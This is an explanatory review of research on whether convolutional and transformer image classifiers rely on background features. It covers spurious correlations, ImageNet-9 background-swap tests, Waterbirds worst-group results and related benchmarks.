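# Do Deep Image Classifiers Learn Background Features? Evidence from Convolutional Networks and Transformers

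## Object, background and what it means for a network to learn a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "fire engine". Nearly all current ones are deep neural networks. Such a network learns a rule for telling a cow from a camel by fitting a large collection of labelled photographs. The usual version of ImageNet, the best-known collection, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. These photographs also show the object's surroundings. A cow is usually in a field, and the label "cow" applies to the whole picture without marking which pixels are animal and which are grass. The rule the network learns may therefore involve the grass as well as the cow.

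### From pixels to a label

A network is a stack of layers, each made of many small units. The Stanford CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe a unit as multiplying each of its inputs by a weight, adding up the results and usually applying a non-linear function to the sum. The most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, a) for a sum a, so positive sums stay the same and negative sums become zero. A ReLU unit is therefore active on some pictures and outputs zero on others, and only the pictures that activate it change its weights during training.

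The last layer turns the final activations x (the outputs of the units before it) into one score per class, z_k = w_k · x. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, s_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For a picture with true label y, the cross-entropy loss is −log s_y, which is about 0.11 when s_y is 0.9 and 2.30 when s_y is 0.1. *Ensemble Soft-Margin Softmax Loss for Image Classification* (2018) sets out the calculation in this form.

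Training starts from random weights and repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of pictures, computes how the average loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The loss depends only on the probability of the right label, so training increases a weight that responds to grass whenever doing so raises the probability of "cow" for pictures of cows.

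In a convolutional network (CNN), a unit is a small filter, often a 3 × 3 grid of weights, that slides over the picture and computes the same sum at every position. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to these maps, and pooling steps shrink the maps by merging neighbouring values, so units deep in the network respond to large parts of the picture. Many CNNs, including the ResNet family, average each map over the whole picture just before the last layer, so the last layer receives a measure of how much of each pattern was present but no direct record of where.

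*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into square patches instead. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the Base model), and the network adds a learned vector for the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence. In each layer the vectors exchange information by attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector, and the match between one vector's query and another's key determines how much of the second vector's value goes into the first vector's update. After the last layer, a classification head computes the label from the class token alone. Early CNN filters cover only a small neighbourhood, whereas attention lets the class token draw on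 any patch from the first layer onward. Neither design has a dedicated part for separating object from background.

### What "feature" refers to

Writers on neural networks use "feature" to mean quite different things, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) acknowledges that the notion is not trivial. Sometimes a feature is something in the picture, such as horns, stripes or grass.

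Sometimes it means a part of the network. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call each unit in the layer before the class scores a "neural feature". Others look for directions. The activations of a layer on one picture form a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and the presence of grass might shift that point along a line that no single unit tracks. (A straight line is not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues list concepts that language models lay out in a circle, such as the days of the week.)

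Some authors use "feature" only for something that affects the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature to be causally relevant to a concept as well as predictive of it. "The network learned grass" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. A photograph can contain grass that no unit responds to, and even when a unit does respond, it may have no effect on the label.

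The main distinction in image content is between the object and everything else. A core feature is part of the object and predicts the label wherever the classifier is used, like the muzzle of a cow. A background feature is content outside the object, whether or not it correlates with the label. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. The standard example is grass behind cows. An uncorrelated background feature carries no information about the label, even in the training data.

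### Cows, camels and grass

Suppose the training set has 50 photographs of cows and 50 of camels. 45 of the cows stand on grass and 5 on sand, while 5 of the camels stand on grass and 45 on sand. Cows then appear in 90% of the photographs with grass. A classifier that labels every photograph with grass "cow" and every photograph with sand "camel" gets 90 of the 100 right without using any features of the animal. If instead 25 cows and 25 camels stand on grass, half the photographs with grass show cows, so grass doesn't help the classifier tell the two animals apart.

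A model with a single weight shows what gradient descent does with each set. Let g be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, let y be +1 for cow and −1 for camel, and let the model's score for cow over camel be w·g. The loss is log(1 + exp(−y·w·g)), and at w = 0 its average slope is −½ times the average of y·g. In the 45/5 set, y·g is +1 in 90 photographs and −1 in 10, so the average is 0.8 and the slope is −0.4. Gradient descent raises w until the model assigns cow a probability of 90% wherever there is grass (w = ln 9, about 2.2). In the 25/25 set, the average is zero, so the slope is zero and w stays at 0. This second result holds for a single weight but can fail in a network of ReLU units, some of which fire mostly for one class.

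The 45 cows on grass and 45 camels on sand are the majority groups, and the 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass are the minority groups. The grass rule misclassifies every photograph in the minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even though its overall accuracy is 90%. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, has the same four-group layout. The rule will still score 90% on a test set drawn in the same proportions as the training set. If the proportions reverse, so that 45 of 50 camels stand on grass and 45 of 50 cows on sand, its accuracy falls to 10%. Such a difference between the training images and the images a model is later used on is called a distribution shift.

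*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines a correlation as spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Its example is two sets of photographs from different countries, one with 80% of the cows on pasture and the other with 90%. The link between cow and pasture is strong in both sets, but its strength varies, which suggests that pasture is not part of being a cow. Shuffling the two sets together, which is normal practice, discards that evidence.

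Arjovsky and colleagues offered the story of the cow on the beach as a thought experiment, but later papers often retell it as an actual experiment. Singla and Feizi, for instance, describe a CNN that learned to associate pasture with cows and failed to recognize cows on beaches.

The cow and camel example draws on a real observation, though only of cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. It recognised a cow in an alpine pasture, missed cows on a beach, and gave nothing more specific than "mammal" for the animal in another seaside picture. Their measurements come from automatic wildlife cameras. A CNN's error in identifying the animal was 19.06% at camera locations from its training set and 41.04% at new ones, though a new location changes the lighting and camera angle as well as the scenery.

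### Encoding, use and harm

One can ask whether a trained network encodes a background feature, whether it uses the feature, and whether that use does any harm. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

A network encodes a feature if a simple classifier can predict the feature from the network's activations. The usual test is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The experimenter freezes the network, records the activations h of one layer on many photographs, and trains a separate classifier, ŷ = softmax(Wh + b), to predict, for example, grass or sand from h. If the probe does better than chance on new photographs, the layer contains information about the feature. If the probe fails, that is weaker evidence that the information is absent. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*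 (2026) points out that when a layer packs many features on top of one another, a linear probe can miss some that are present.

Probes can detect features that a network did not learn in training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained CNNs on pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which only one of the three properties determined the label. After training, probes could read the other two properties with above-chance accuracy. But probes could also read all three from networks with random weights, and they read colour perfectly from at least one layer of both CNN designs in the study. Training made the irrelevant properties harder to read. So a probe that finds grass in a trained network shows that training put it there only if the same probe does worse on an untrained copy.

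A network uses a feature if changing the feature changes the network's answer. The direct way to test this is to change the picture, for example by moving the cow onto sand. Experimenters can also intervene inside the network. If w is the direction that a probe has found for grass, they can remove it by replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, then check whether the labels change. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged labels would not show that the network ignores grass, because it may hold the same information in another form elsewhere.

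A network may encode a feature without using it, and there is evidence that this happens in practice. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) found that probes could decode the class well from some inner layers of vision transformers, but the probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the network's decision. Attribution maps are meant to measure use directly by scoring each region of a picture for its importance to the answer, but they have difficulties of their own.

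Harm is the least settled of the three, because it depends on what people want from the classifier. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see what "spurious" meant in each. Only 12 relied on the statistical definition, a correlation without a causal link. The most common objection, found in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to new data. In 104 papers the objection was that it was irrelevant to the task, and in fewer that a human would not use it or that it could hurt someone. A non-causal correlation can still be useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night does not cause the tides but would help to predict them, because the moon affects both.

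*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses a narrower test. It counts a feature as harmful if the feature alone triggers a label when the labelled object is absent, as when a classifier answers "hummingbird" to a bird feeder with no bird. This test detects false alarms but not misses, such as the cow on the beach, so a network could pass one test and fail the other.

### Hard cases

The sea behind a ship is background by any definition, yet a person would also use it to identify an indistinct ship on the horizon. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) say in *Time for a Background Check!* that a network that names the object from the background alone may be using helpful context or exploiting a bias in the data. The network's answers on those pictures can't show which, because that depends on where the classifier will be used. The sea is a good clue when sorting holiday photographs but would mislead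 a classifier meant to find ships in dry dock.

Objects that often appear together are harder to divide into object and background, because the list of labels determines which one counts as the object. Many ImageNet photographs of the tench, a fish, show an angler holding it up. Bell and Wang observe that ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person", so the angler is background. Singla and Feizi's examples of spurious features include fingers for the class "band aid", flowers for "butterfly" and, more debatably, the neighbouring keys for "space bar". A feature is core or spurious only relative to a class. A jet of water, for example, is a feature of both "fireboat" and "fountain", but it is surely closer to a core feature of "fountain". Sehwag and colleagues do not think foreground and background can feasibly be separated in datasets whose labels name scenes or textures.

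Watermarks seem easy to classify as background, since a photographer's stamp is not part of an animal. Chest X-rays have a similar marker, a small metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia-detection network that learned to respond to this token, whose position differed between hospitals, as did the rate of disease. The feature is clearly spurious, but it may still predict pneumonia well within the hospitals that supplied the training images, so the network's errors appear when it is used at a new hospital.

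Some features have no location in the image. Blur, sharpening and JPEG compression affect every pixel, including those of the object, so cutting out the background does not remove them. They count as background features here because they are not properties of the object. They can still correlate with the label. For example, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) found that web photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

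To see what such a link does, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one of the 22 at random to each class, so that many classes shared a setting. A chosen share of each class's images got the setting of their class, and the rest got a random one. They then trained a ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, on each version. When the settings were random, a linear probe could barely tell them apart from the network's activations. As the link to the label strengthened, the probe improved, and so did the influence of compression on which images the network placed close together. (That second measure relies on a nearest-neighbour classifier applied to the activations, so it is near to a test of use without quite being one.)

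With a strong link, the networks were less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images recompressed by the same rule as the training set.

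## Tests that remove or replace the background

An experimenter can test whether a trained classifier uses the background by cutting a photograph of a cow in a field along the animal's outline. This gives three kinds of test picture: the field with a blank where the cow stood, the cow on a blank canvas, and the cow in front of a background from another photograph. The network's weights stay fixed. If the network labels the empty field "cow", the field alone is enough to produce that label. If it stops predicting "cow" when the animal is pasted onto sand, either the new background or the cutting and pasting caused the error, and much of the work in designing these tests goes into distinguishing the two.

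### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

ImageNet-9 is the standard set of such pictures. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish). They separated objects from backgrounds with bounding boxes and an automatic outlining algorithm, then made seven altered versions. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 that they trained on all the unaltered ImageNet photographs of the nine classes.

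| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | cut out and pasted | from another picture of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | cut out | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out and pasted | from a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | cut out and pasted | from a picture of the next class in the list | 71.2% |
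| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-T | rectangle of copied background | unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged | 34.0% |

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Here it is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. The network therefore classifies about 143 fewer of every 1,000 pasted objects correctly when the background no longer fits the class.

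The gap is measured between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand because pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old scene. Both versions have these faults, so subtracting one from the other removes most of their effect. Accuracy falls 20.7 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, but 6.4 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the object's own class. The gap slightly understates the influence of a wrong background, because Mixed-Rand draws from all nine classes and about one picture in nine gets a fitting background by chance.

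A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a smaller gap of 6.0 points (82.3% against 76.3%). Across all the networks in the study, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on only the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this difference, but training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points and adding more pictures hardly changed it, so they left the question open.

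The gap between accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand depends on what a network has learned. A network trained on Mixed-Rand pictures, whose backgrounds are unrelated to the label, had almost no gap, scoring 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. However, it scored only 73.2% on ordinary photographs, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the unaltered versions.

The gap has not closed since 2020. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, report a gap of 4.7 points for a ResNet-152 and 6.0 for a vision transformer with DINOv2 pretraining, which uses no labels. Their own model, which discards the patches outside the object before classifying, still had a gap of 2.4 points. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*,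 report that a standard ResNet-50 scores 82.9% on ImageNet and 74.8% on ImageNet-BG, a test set with manually replaced backgrounds. That comparison has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so the 8.1-point difference includes any accuracy lost to the editing itself.

### Backgrounds alone, and backgrounds chosen to fool

Xiao and colleagues used the background-only pictures for both training and testing. Networks trained only on backgrounds reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy on ordinary photographs, where guessing gives 11%, so ImageNet backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the label. This result doesn't show whether networks that also see the object use that information. The 43.6% in the table is more relevant to that question, because it comes from a network trained on whole photographs and tested on backgrounds with the object covered.

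The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored only 17.8% on the same test, but this figure is hard to interpret because the patch covering each object still reveals its approximate size, which is a clue to its class. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on these pictures. So 11% is too low a baseline, and the 17.8% may have little to do with the background.

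Xiao and colleagues also examined the photographs individually. A network trained on the ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures classified 35% of the test photographs correctly with their original backgrounds but failed when the same object had a random background. They conclude that the network requires the background for those pictures. This is probably an overestimate. The same network's accuracy falls from 86.0% on Original to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the background still points to the right class, so pasting and the loss of the particular scene could account for about a third of the 35%. In 3% of the photographs, the original background misled the network about an object it could otherwise classify correctly.

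Tests with random backgrounds measure the average case. To measure the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background that would make the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's, and they found one for 87.5% of the objects. Some backgrounds worked on many objects. The most effective one from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% figure is alarming if an adversary might choose the scene, but it is less informative about ordinary use because a search over many backgrounds needs only one success per object.

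### Why stronger networks respond more to backgrounds and need them less

Sehwag and colleagues ran both halves of the test on 32 networks, from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt CNN trained on about a billion images. They used 31,801 ImageNet photographs where the object filled 5% to 70% of the picture. When a white patch covered the object, ResNet-18 still labeled 0.89% of the photographs correctly, a ResNet-101 labeled 1.55% correctly, and the large ResNeXt 5.88%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. By this measure, backgrounds had more influence on the more expressive networks (those able to represent more complicated rules).

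Then they kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. Every network lost accuracy, but the more expressive ones lost less. Xiao and colleagues found the same two trends that year. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have higher accuracy on backgrounds alone and a smaller gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

These findings are compatible because a network adds up evidence from the whole image, and a better network can extract more from both the object and the background. Suppose a weak network gives the right label 2 points for the object and 1 for a matching background, while a strong network gives 5 and 2. In both networks, some wrong label always gets 1.5 points by chance. When shown only the background, the weak network is wrong (1 against 1.5) and the strong one is right (2 against 1.5). If the object is placed on a background that matches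 the wrong label, the weak network gives the right label 2 points and the wrong one 2.5, so its answer is wrong. The strong network gives them 5 and 3.5, so its answer is right. The background adds twice as many points in the strong network but no longer changes the answer. A small background gap is therefore poor evidence that a network does not use backgrounds, since accuracy depends only on which label scores highest.

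The rise from 0.89% to 5.88% may have other causes. ImageNet's bounding boxes are imperfect, and Sehwag and colleagues mention pictures of ants in which the box misses some of the ants. To account for this, they compare networks with one another, assuming that such errors affect all of them. But a strong network may well recognise a leftover ant that a weak one overlooks, which would look like growing use of the background. Expressive power also went together with training data in this collection, so the trend doesn't show which was responsible.

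### A pairing that is hard for classifiers in general

A background that causes one network to misclassify a picture may not cause errors in any other network. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether whole combinations of object and background, such as trucks on the sea, are hard for classifiers that were not used to choose them.

Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines drawn around the objects. There were 100 cut-outs of each kind of object and 100 crops of each kind of background, with a single material such as grass or sea filling at least 90% of each crop. Li pasted every cut-out once onto each kind of background, making 6,400 pictures across 64 combinations. All the objects were centred and the same size. To get a classifier's answer, Li added up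 the probabilities of the ImageNet classes belonging to each of the eight object labels and took the label with the highest total.

The classifiers were 40 ImageNet networks from different families, including CNNs and transformers, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li sorted them by accuracy, paired them in order, and tossed a coin to assign one of each pair to the selection half and the other to the evaluation half.

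The selection half measured how much each background hurts each object. If a_m(f, b) is the accuracy of classifier m on object f over background b, the effect of the background is

e(f, b) = average over m of [a_m(f, b) − a_m(f, grey)],

where grey stands for the same cut-outs on a flat grey canvas. For airplanes on buildings the effect was −0.513, a loss of 51 points. For dogs it was close to zero on every background, probably in part because 118 ImageNet classes count as "dog" and only one as "airplane". A pairing gives each object a different background, and there are 8! = 40,320 ways to do that. The hardest pairing is the one with the lowest sum of effects.

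Li then tested the evaluation half on the hardest pairing and 200 random ones. Every pairing uses the same cut-outs and background crops equally often, so pairings differ only in which cut-out goes with which crop. On the photographs Li had used to choose the hardest pairing, mean accuracy was 49.8% on random pairings and 42.4% on the hardest one. This gap partly reflects chance, because the hardest pairing was the worst of 40,320 candidates. After Li corrected for the search, the lower bound on the drop was only 1.3 points, below the 3-point minimum Li had set in advance.

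So the evidence rests on a second set of 1,600 photographs that no classifier had seen during the choice. Accuracy on these fell by 6.6 points across 14 classifiers, from 50.3% to 43.7%, with a lower bound of 4.2 points on the drop. On a third set of photographs, it fell by 7.1 points across all 20 classifiers in the evaluation half. Every classifier lost accuracy, and as in 2020, the weaker ones lost the most. VGG-16, an old CNN, lost 11.5 points, while the much more accurate FocalNet-B lost 1.8.

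The drop varies widely across objects. The table lists each object's drop for the second set of photographs, alongside the share of COCO's photographs of that object that also show the background in question.

| Object and background | Drop against random pairings (points) | COCO photographs of the object that show this background |
|---|---|---|
| airplane on building | 22.9 | 37% |
| truck on sea | 13.9 | 2% |
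| bus on concrete wall | 6.9 | 19% |
| cat on grass | 6.4 | 5% |
| horse on snow | 2.6 | 3% |
| dog on sky | 1.3 | 18% |
| train on tree | 0.2 | 60% |
| car on clouds | −1.8 | 16% |

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea make up about 70% of the total. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowers accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6, an estimate too uncertain to meet Li's criterion. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, namely that a few pairings are reliably hard for many different networks and most others matter little.

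### What changes besides the background

Cutting and pasting alters a picture in ways unrelated to the background, and the bottom three rows of the ImageNet-9 table show how large the effects can be. All three versions keep the background and hide the object, but the same network's accuracy varies with what fills the hole. It scores 55.8% with a black silhouette, which helps by still showing the object's shape. A black rectangle hides the shape but is unusual in a photograph, and the network scores 34.0%. When strips of the surrounding background fill the rectangle instead, it scores 43.6%.

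Accuracy also depends on which background replaces the original. On a smaller collection, VOC12, Sehwag and colleagues found that ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and to 46% on textures, although neither is a natural setting for any object. Later experiments therefore tend to use more than one replacement. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), for example, puts cut-out objects on black, white and random noise as controls. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand only where the two pictures show the same object at the same place and size, and uses Only-FG as a second reference in case the result depends on one donor photograph.

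Mixed-Same remains the usual control for pasting, and results on it show that pasting still lowers accuracy. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), linear probes on three vision transformers lost 6 to 7 points between Original and Mixed-Same, and 17 to 19 between Original and Mixed-Rand. More than a third of the total loss therefore occurred with backgrounds that still matched the class. Some of that third may still be a real effect of background, because a photograph's own scene can fit its object better than another scene from the same class does. For example, Mixed-Same can put a duck in a forest, because both come from bird photographs.

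Li's control avoids this ambiguity by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. The object, the scene and their relation stay the same, so any change in the classifier's answer must come from the blending at the edge or the extra round of cropping and resizing. Li dropped a classifier from the main comparison if its number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by more than 8. Six of the 20 classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, so the headline figure covers the other 14. Four of the six failed because pasting made them more accurate. The drop is 6.9 points with all 20 included, so the exclusions did not cause it.

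Li reports a weakness in the check, which counts only the net change in correct answers. Pasting caused PoolFormer-S24, one of the excluded networks, to lose 9 correct answers and gain 26, but a network that lost 20 and gained 20 would pass. The check also cannot detect a fault that appears only on certain backgrounds. For example, an airplane cut from a blue sky may keep a thin blue rim that would be invisible against another sky but conspicuous against a building. Li trimmed the outlines by one pixel to test for such problems, and the drop was 6.8 points instead of 6.6. Blurring the outlines also made little difference.

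Fixing the size and position of every object removes the clue that Xiao and colleagues found in their covered pictures. It also makes the scenes less natural, since a truck and a cat take up the same share of the frame. Real photographs avoid these problems. Li mentions CounterAnimal, a benchmark that uses them to compare animals in common and uncommon surroundings, but the animals themselves also differ between the two sets.

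### From use to reasons

When accuracy falls on a new background, the network may have lost helpful evidence, gained misleading evidence, or had more trouble finding the object. The ImageNet-9 table gives some support to the first two explanations. The ResNet-50 scores 89.9% with a fitting background, 84.1% with a black one, and 75.6% with a random one. Li's measurements are evidence against the first explanation, because a fitting background did not always help. Almost no background raised accuracy above flat grey, and even airplanes scored about 5 points lower on sky than on grey. The results may differ because grey reduces accuracy less than black does, or because a background of pure sky lacks whatever made the same-class scenes in ImageNet-9 useful.

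The size of a network's reaction to a changed background also doesn't fully show how the network uses backgrounds. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) examined 72 networks on ImageNet-9 by gradually revealing two pictures of the same object on different backgrounds and tracking the difference between the network's scores for them. Some differences kept the same direction to the end, some reversed, and others were large in the half-revealed pictures but vanished in the complete ones. In 8,289 matched cases where the overall reactions were almost equal in size, the split into these three types agreed with an independent test of the network's behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for size alone. The three types describe how networks use backgrounds in more detail but, as the paper notes, do not identify the cause of a reaction.

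When classifiers fail to recognise airplanes placed on building backgrounds, the cause can remain unclear. The networks may have learned from ImageNet that aircraft appear with sky, and so treat a building as evidence against an airplane. Or the building's windows and straight edges may make a wing hard to pick out, which would require no learned link between aircraft and sky. The COCO counts seem to favour the second explanation, since 37% of the airplane photographs there contain a building. But the classifiers learned from ImageNet, where the share may be different, and a terminal at the edge of a runway looks very different from a façade that fills the frame.

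## Convolutional networks, transformers and the effect of pretraining

Published networks differ in architecture, size, training images and training task, often in all four. Most large ones are also trained in two stages. Experimenters first pretrain the network on a very large, general image collection. They then either fine-tune it, adjusting all its weights for the new task, or freeze it and train only a new last layer. Testing how one of these choices affects a network's use of the background requires networks that differ only in that choice, and such pairs are rare.

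### Noise on the object or on its surroundings

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues compared architectures and training methods by adding noise to part of each picture. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with outlines of the objects. They froze each network, trained a new last layer for the ten classes, and then added random noise to either the object or the background. Every network scored above 90% on clean pictures, so the differences under noise do not simply reflect how well each network classifies clean pictures.

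Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the mean of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The RFS runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest difference possible between the two accuracies, given their mean. For example, a network that scores 80% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects has an RFS of 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. Scores of 95% and 75% are also 20 points apart, but their mean of 85% allows a difference of at most 30 points, so the RFS is 0.67.

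Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below ordinary ResNets. Adversarial training uses pictures with small pixel changes designed to cause errors. The result was surprising because earlier work had linked vulnerability to such changes with reliance on backgrounds. The size of the changes used in training made little difference. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, gave the next lowest RFS.

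Noise adds texture to a picture as well as hiding part of it, so a network that ignored water completely might still make mistakes when noise replaced it. Moayeri and colleagues also painted the backgrounds flat grey, which adds no texture. The adversarially trained ResNets and the SimCLR networks again lost the most accuracy, so their low RFS is probably not just a reaction to noise.

The comparison between architectures is less clear. With weak noise, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets, but their RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while that of ResNets barely changed. Among the transformers, DeiT had a much lower RFS than the original ViTs, although they share the same architecture. DeiT learned from ImageNet alone, with heavy random alteration of the training pictures, whereas the ViTs learned from the much larger ImageNet-21k. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the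 alterations lowered DeiT's RFS, but the amount of data could equally be responsible.

### Waterbirds after large and small pretraining

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, varied the amount of pretraining data. They fine-tuned transformers and CNNs (BiT models, a variant of ResNet) on Waterbirds, in which only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The table compares the transformer and CNN closest to each other in size, with results for each after pretraining on 1.3 million pictures (ImageNet-1k) and on 12.8 million (ImageNet-21k). Consistency is the share of correctly classified birds that the model still classifies correctly after the experimenters switch the background between land and water.

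| Pretraining | Network | Parameters | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-S/16 | 21.8 million | 96.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5 million | 92.1% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-S/16 | 21.8 million | 84.5% | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R50x1 | 23.5 million | 86.3% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The transformer does better than the CNN after pretraining on the larger dataset but worse after pretraining on the smaller one. This reversal is hard to interpret because DeiT and ViT differ in augmentation as well as pretraining data. The two CNN rows are a fairer test of the effect of pretraining data, and in them the larger dataset raised worst-group accuracy by about 12 points.

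The two ImageNet-21k rows give the fairest comparison of architectures, and the transformer leads by 10 points. Part of this lead may come from recognising birds better on any background, since its average accuracy is also higher. Results for the largest networks in the study also suggest this, as ViT-B/16 beat the largest BiT by 89.3% to 80.5% in worst-group accuracy but by only 93.9% to 92.9% in consistency.

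Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its global attention. When they allowed patches to attend only to near neighbours, worst-group accuracy fell steadily. However, they imposed this limit at test time on a network fine-tuned without it, and removing connections that a network has learned to use may cause errors regardless of what those connections did. When they also removed waterbirds on land from the fine-tuning set, both architectures got worse, and the CNN did so faster. The transformer's advantage therefore depends partly on having some counterexamples to learn from.

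### Accuracy as backgrounds fit less well

*How Far Is Too Far?* introduces ImageNet-OOC1k, a test in which backgrounds fit the objects to many different degrees. Waterbirds has only two kinds of background, and those in ImageNet-9 either fit the class or are random. To build the new test, Bersch, Tran and Roig cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with plausible scenery using an inpainting program, which gave them 1,137 backgrounds without objects. They combined 260 of these with objects from 918 classes to make 953,862 new pictures.

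The degree of fit comes from the weights of trained classifiers. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, and related classes tend to have similar vectors, so that "hen" lies near other birds and "holster" near weapons. The distance between classes i and j is

D_ij = 1 − (w_i · w_j) / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖),

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances in ten networks, five transformers and five CNNs, put them on a common scale and averaged them. Each background keeps the class of the object that originally stood in it, and every other class gets a rank by its distance from that one. On a background that once held a hen, another bird would have a low rank and a holster a high one.

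All 35 networks in the study lost accuracy as the rank rose. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, with a mean of 14.5, between the nearest 25 ranks and the farthest 25. CNNs, transformers and CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with their captions) had similarly shaped curves. These results are averages over 260 backgrounds. On 76 of them, accuracy rose with rank. This happened more often in human settings than in natural ones, and Bersch and colleagues do not know why.

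They also tested the empty backgrounds alone. Inpainting removes the clue to the object's size, which was a flaw in ImageNet-9's covered pictures. Six representative networks still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When the networks were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9% when the labels were shuffled. Accuracy on empty backgrounds was highest for BEiT, a family of transformers, and ConvNeXt, a family of CNNs, and lower for CLIP and the older CNNs, so the networks did not divide by architecture.

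There is an obvious risk of circularity, because the distances come from classifiers and eight of the ten classifiers were also among the 35 under test. Three checks address it:

- The eight lost 15.4 points on average. Other networks from the ResNet and EfficientNet families lost 17.2, and networks from families that had no part in the distances lost 13.3.
- Seven of the eight did not consistently lose more when Bersch and colleagues ranked the pictures by the network's own weights instead of another network's (11.4 points against 11.1 on average). ResNet-101 did, with 24.3 against 10.9, but its weights also produced a steep fall of 20.5 points in the other networks.
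- Distances from linear classifiers trained on three label-free networks, none of which was under test, gave a mean fall of 12.0 points.

The result therefore holds regardless of which classifiers supply the distances. It does not hold for distances based on how alike the photographs of two classes look, or on the WordNet dictionary, which gave U-shaped curves in which accuracy recovered at the far end.

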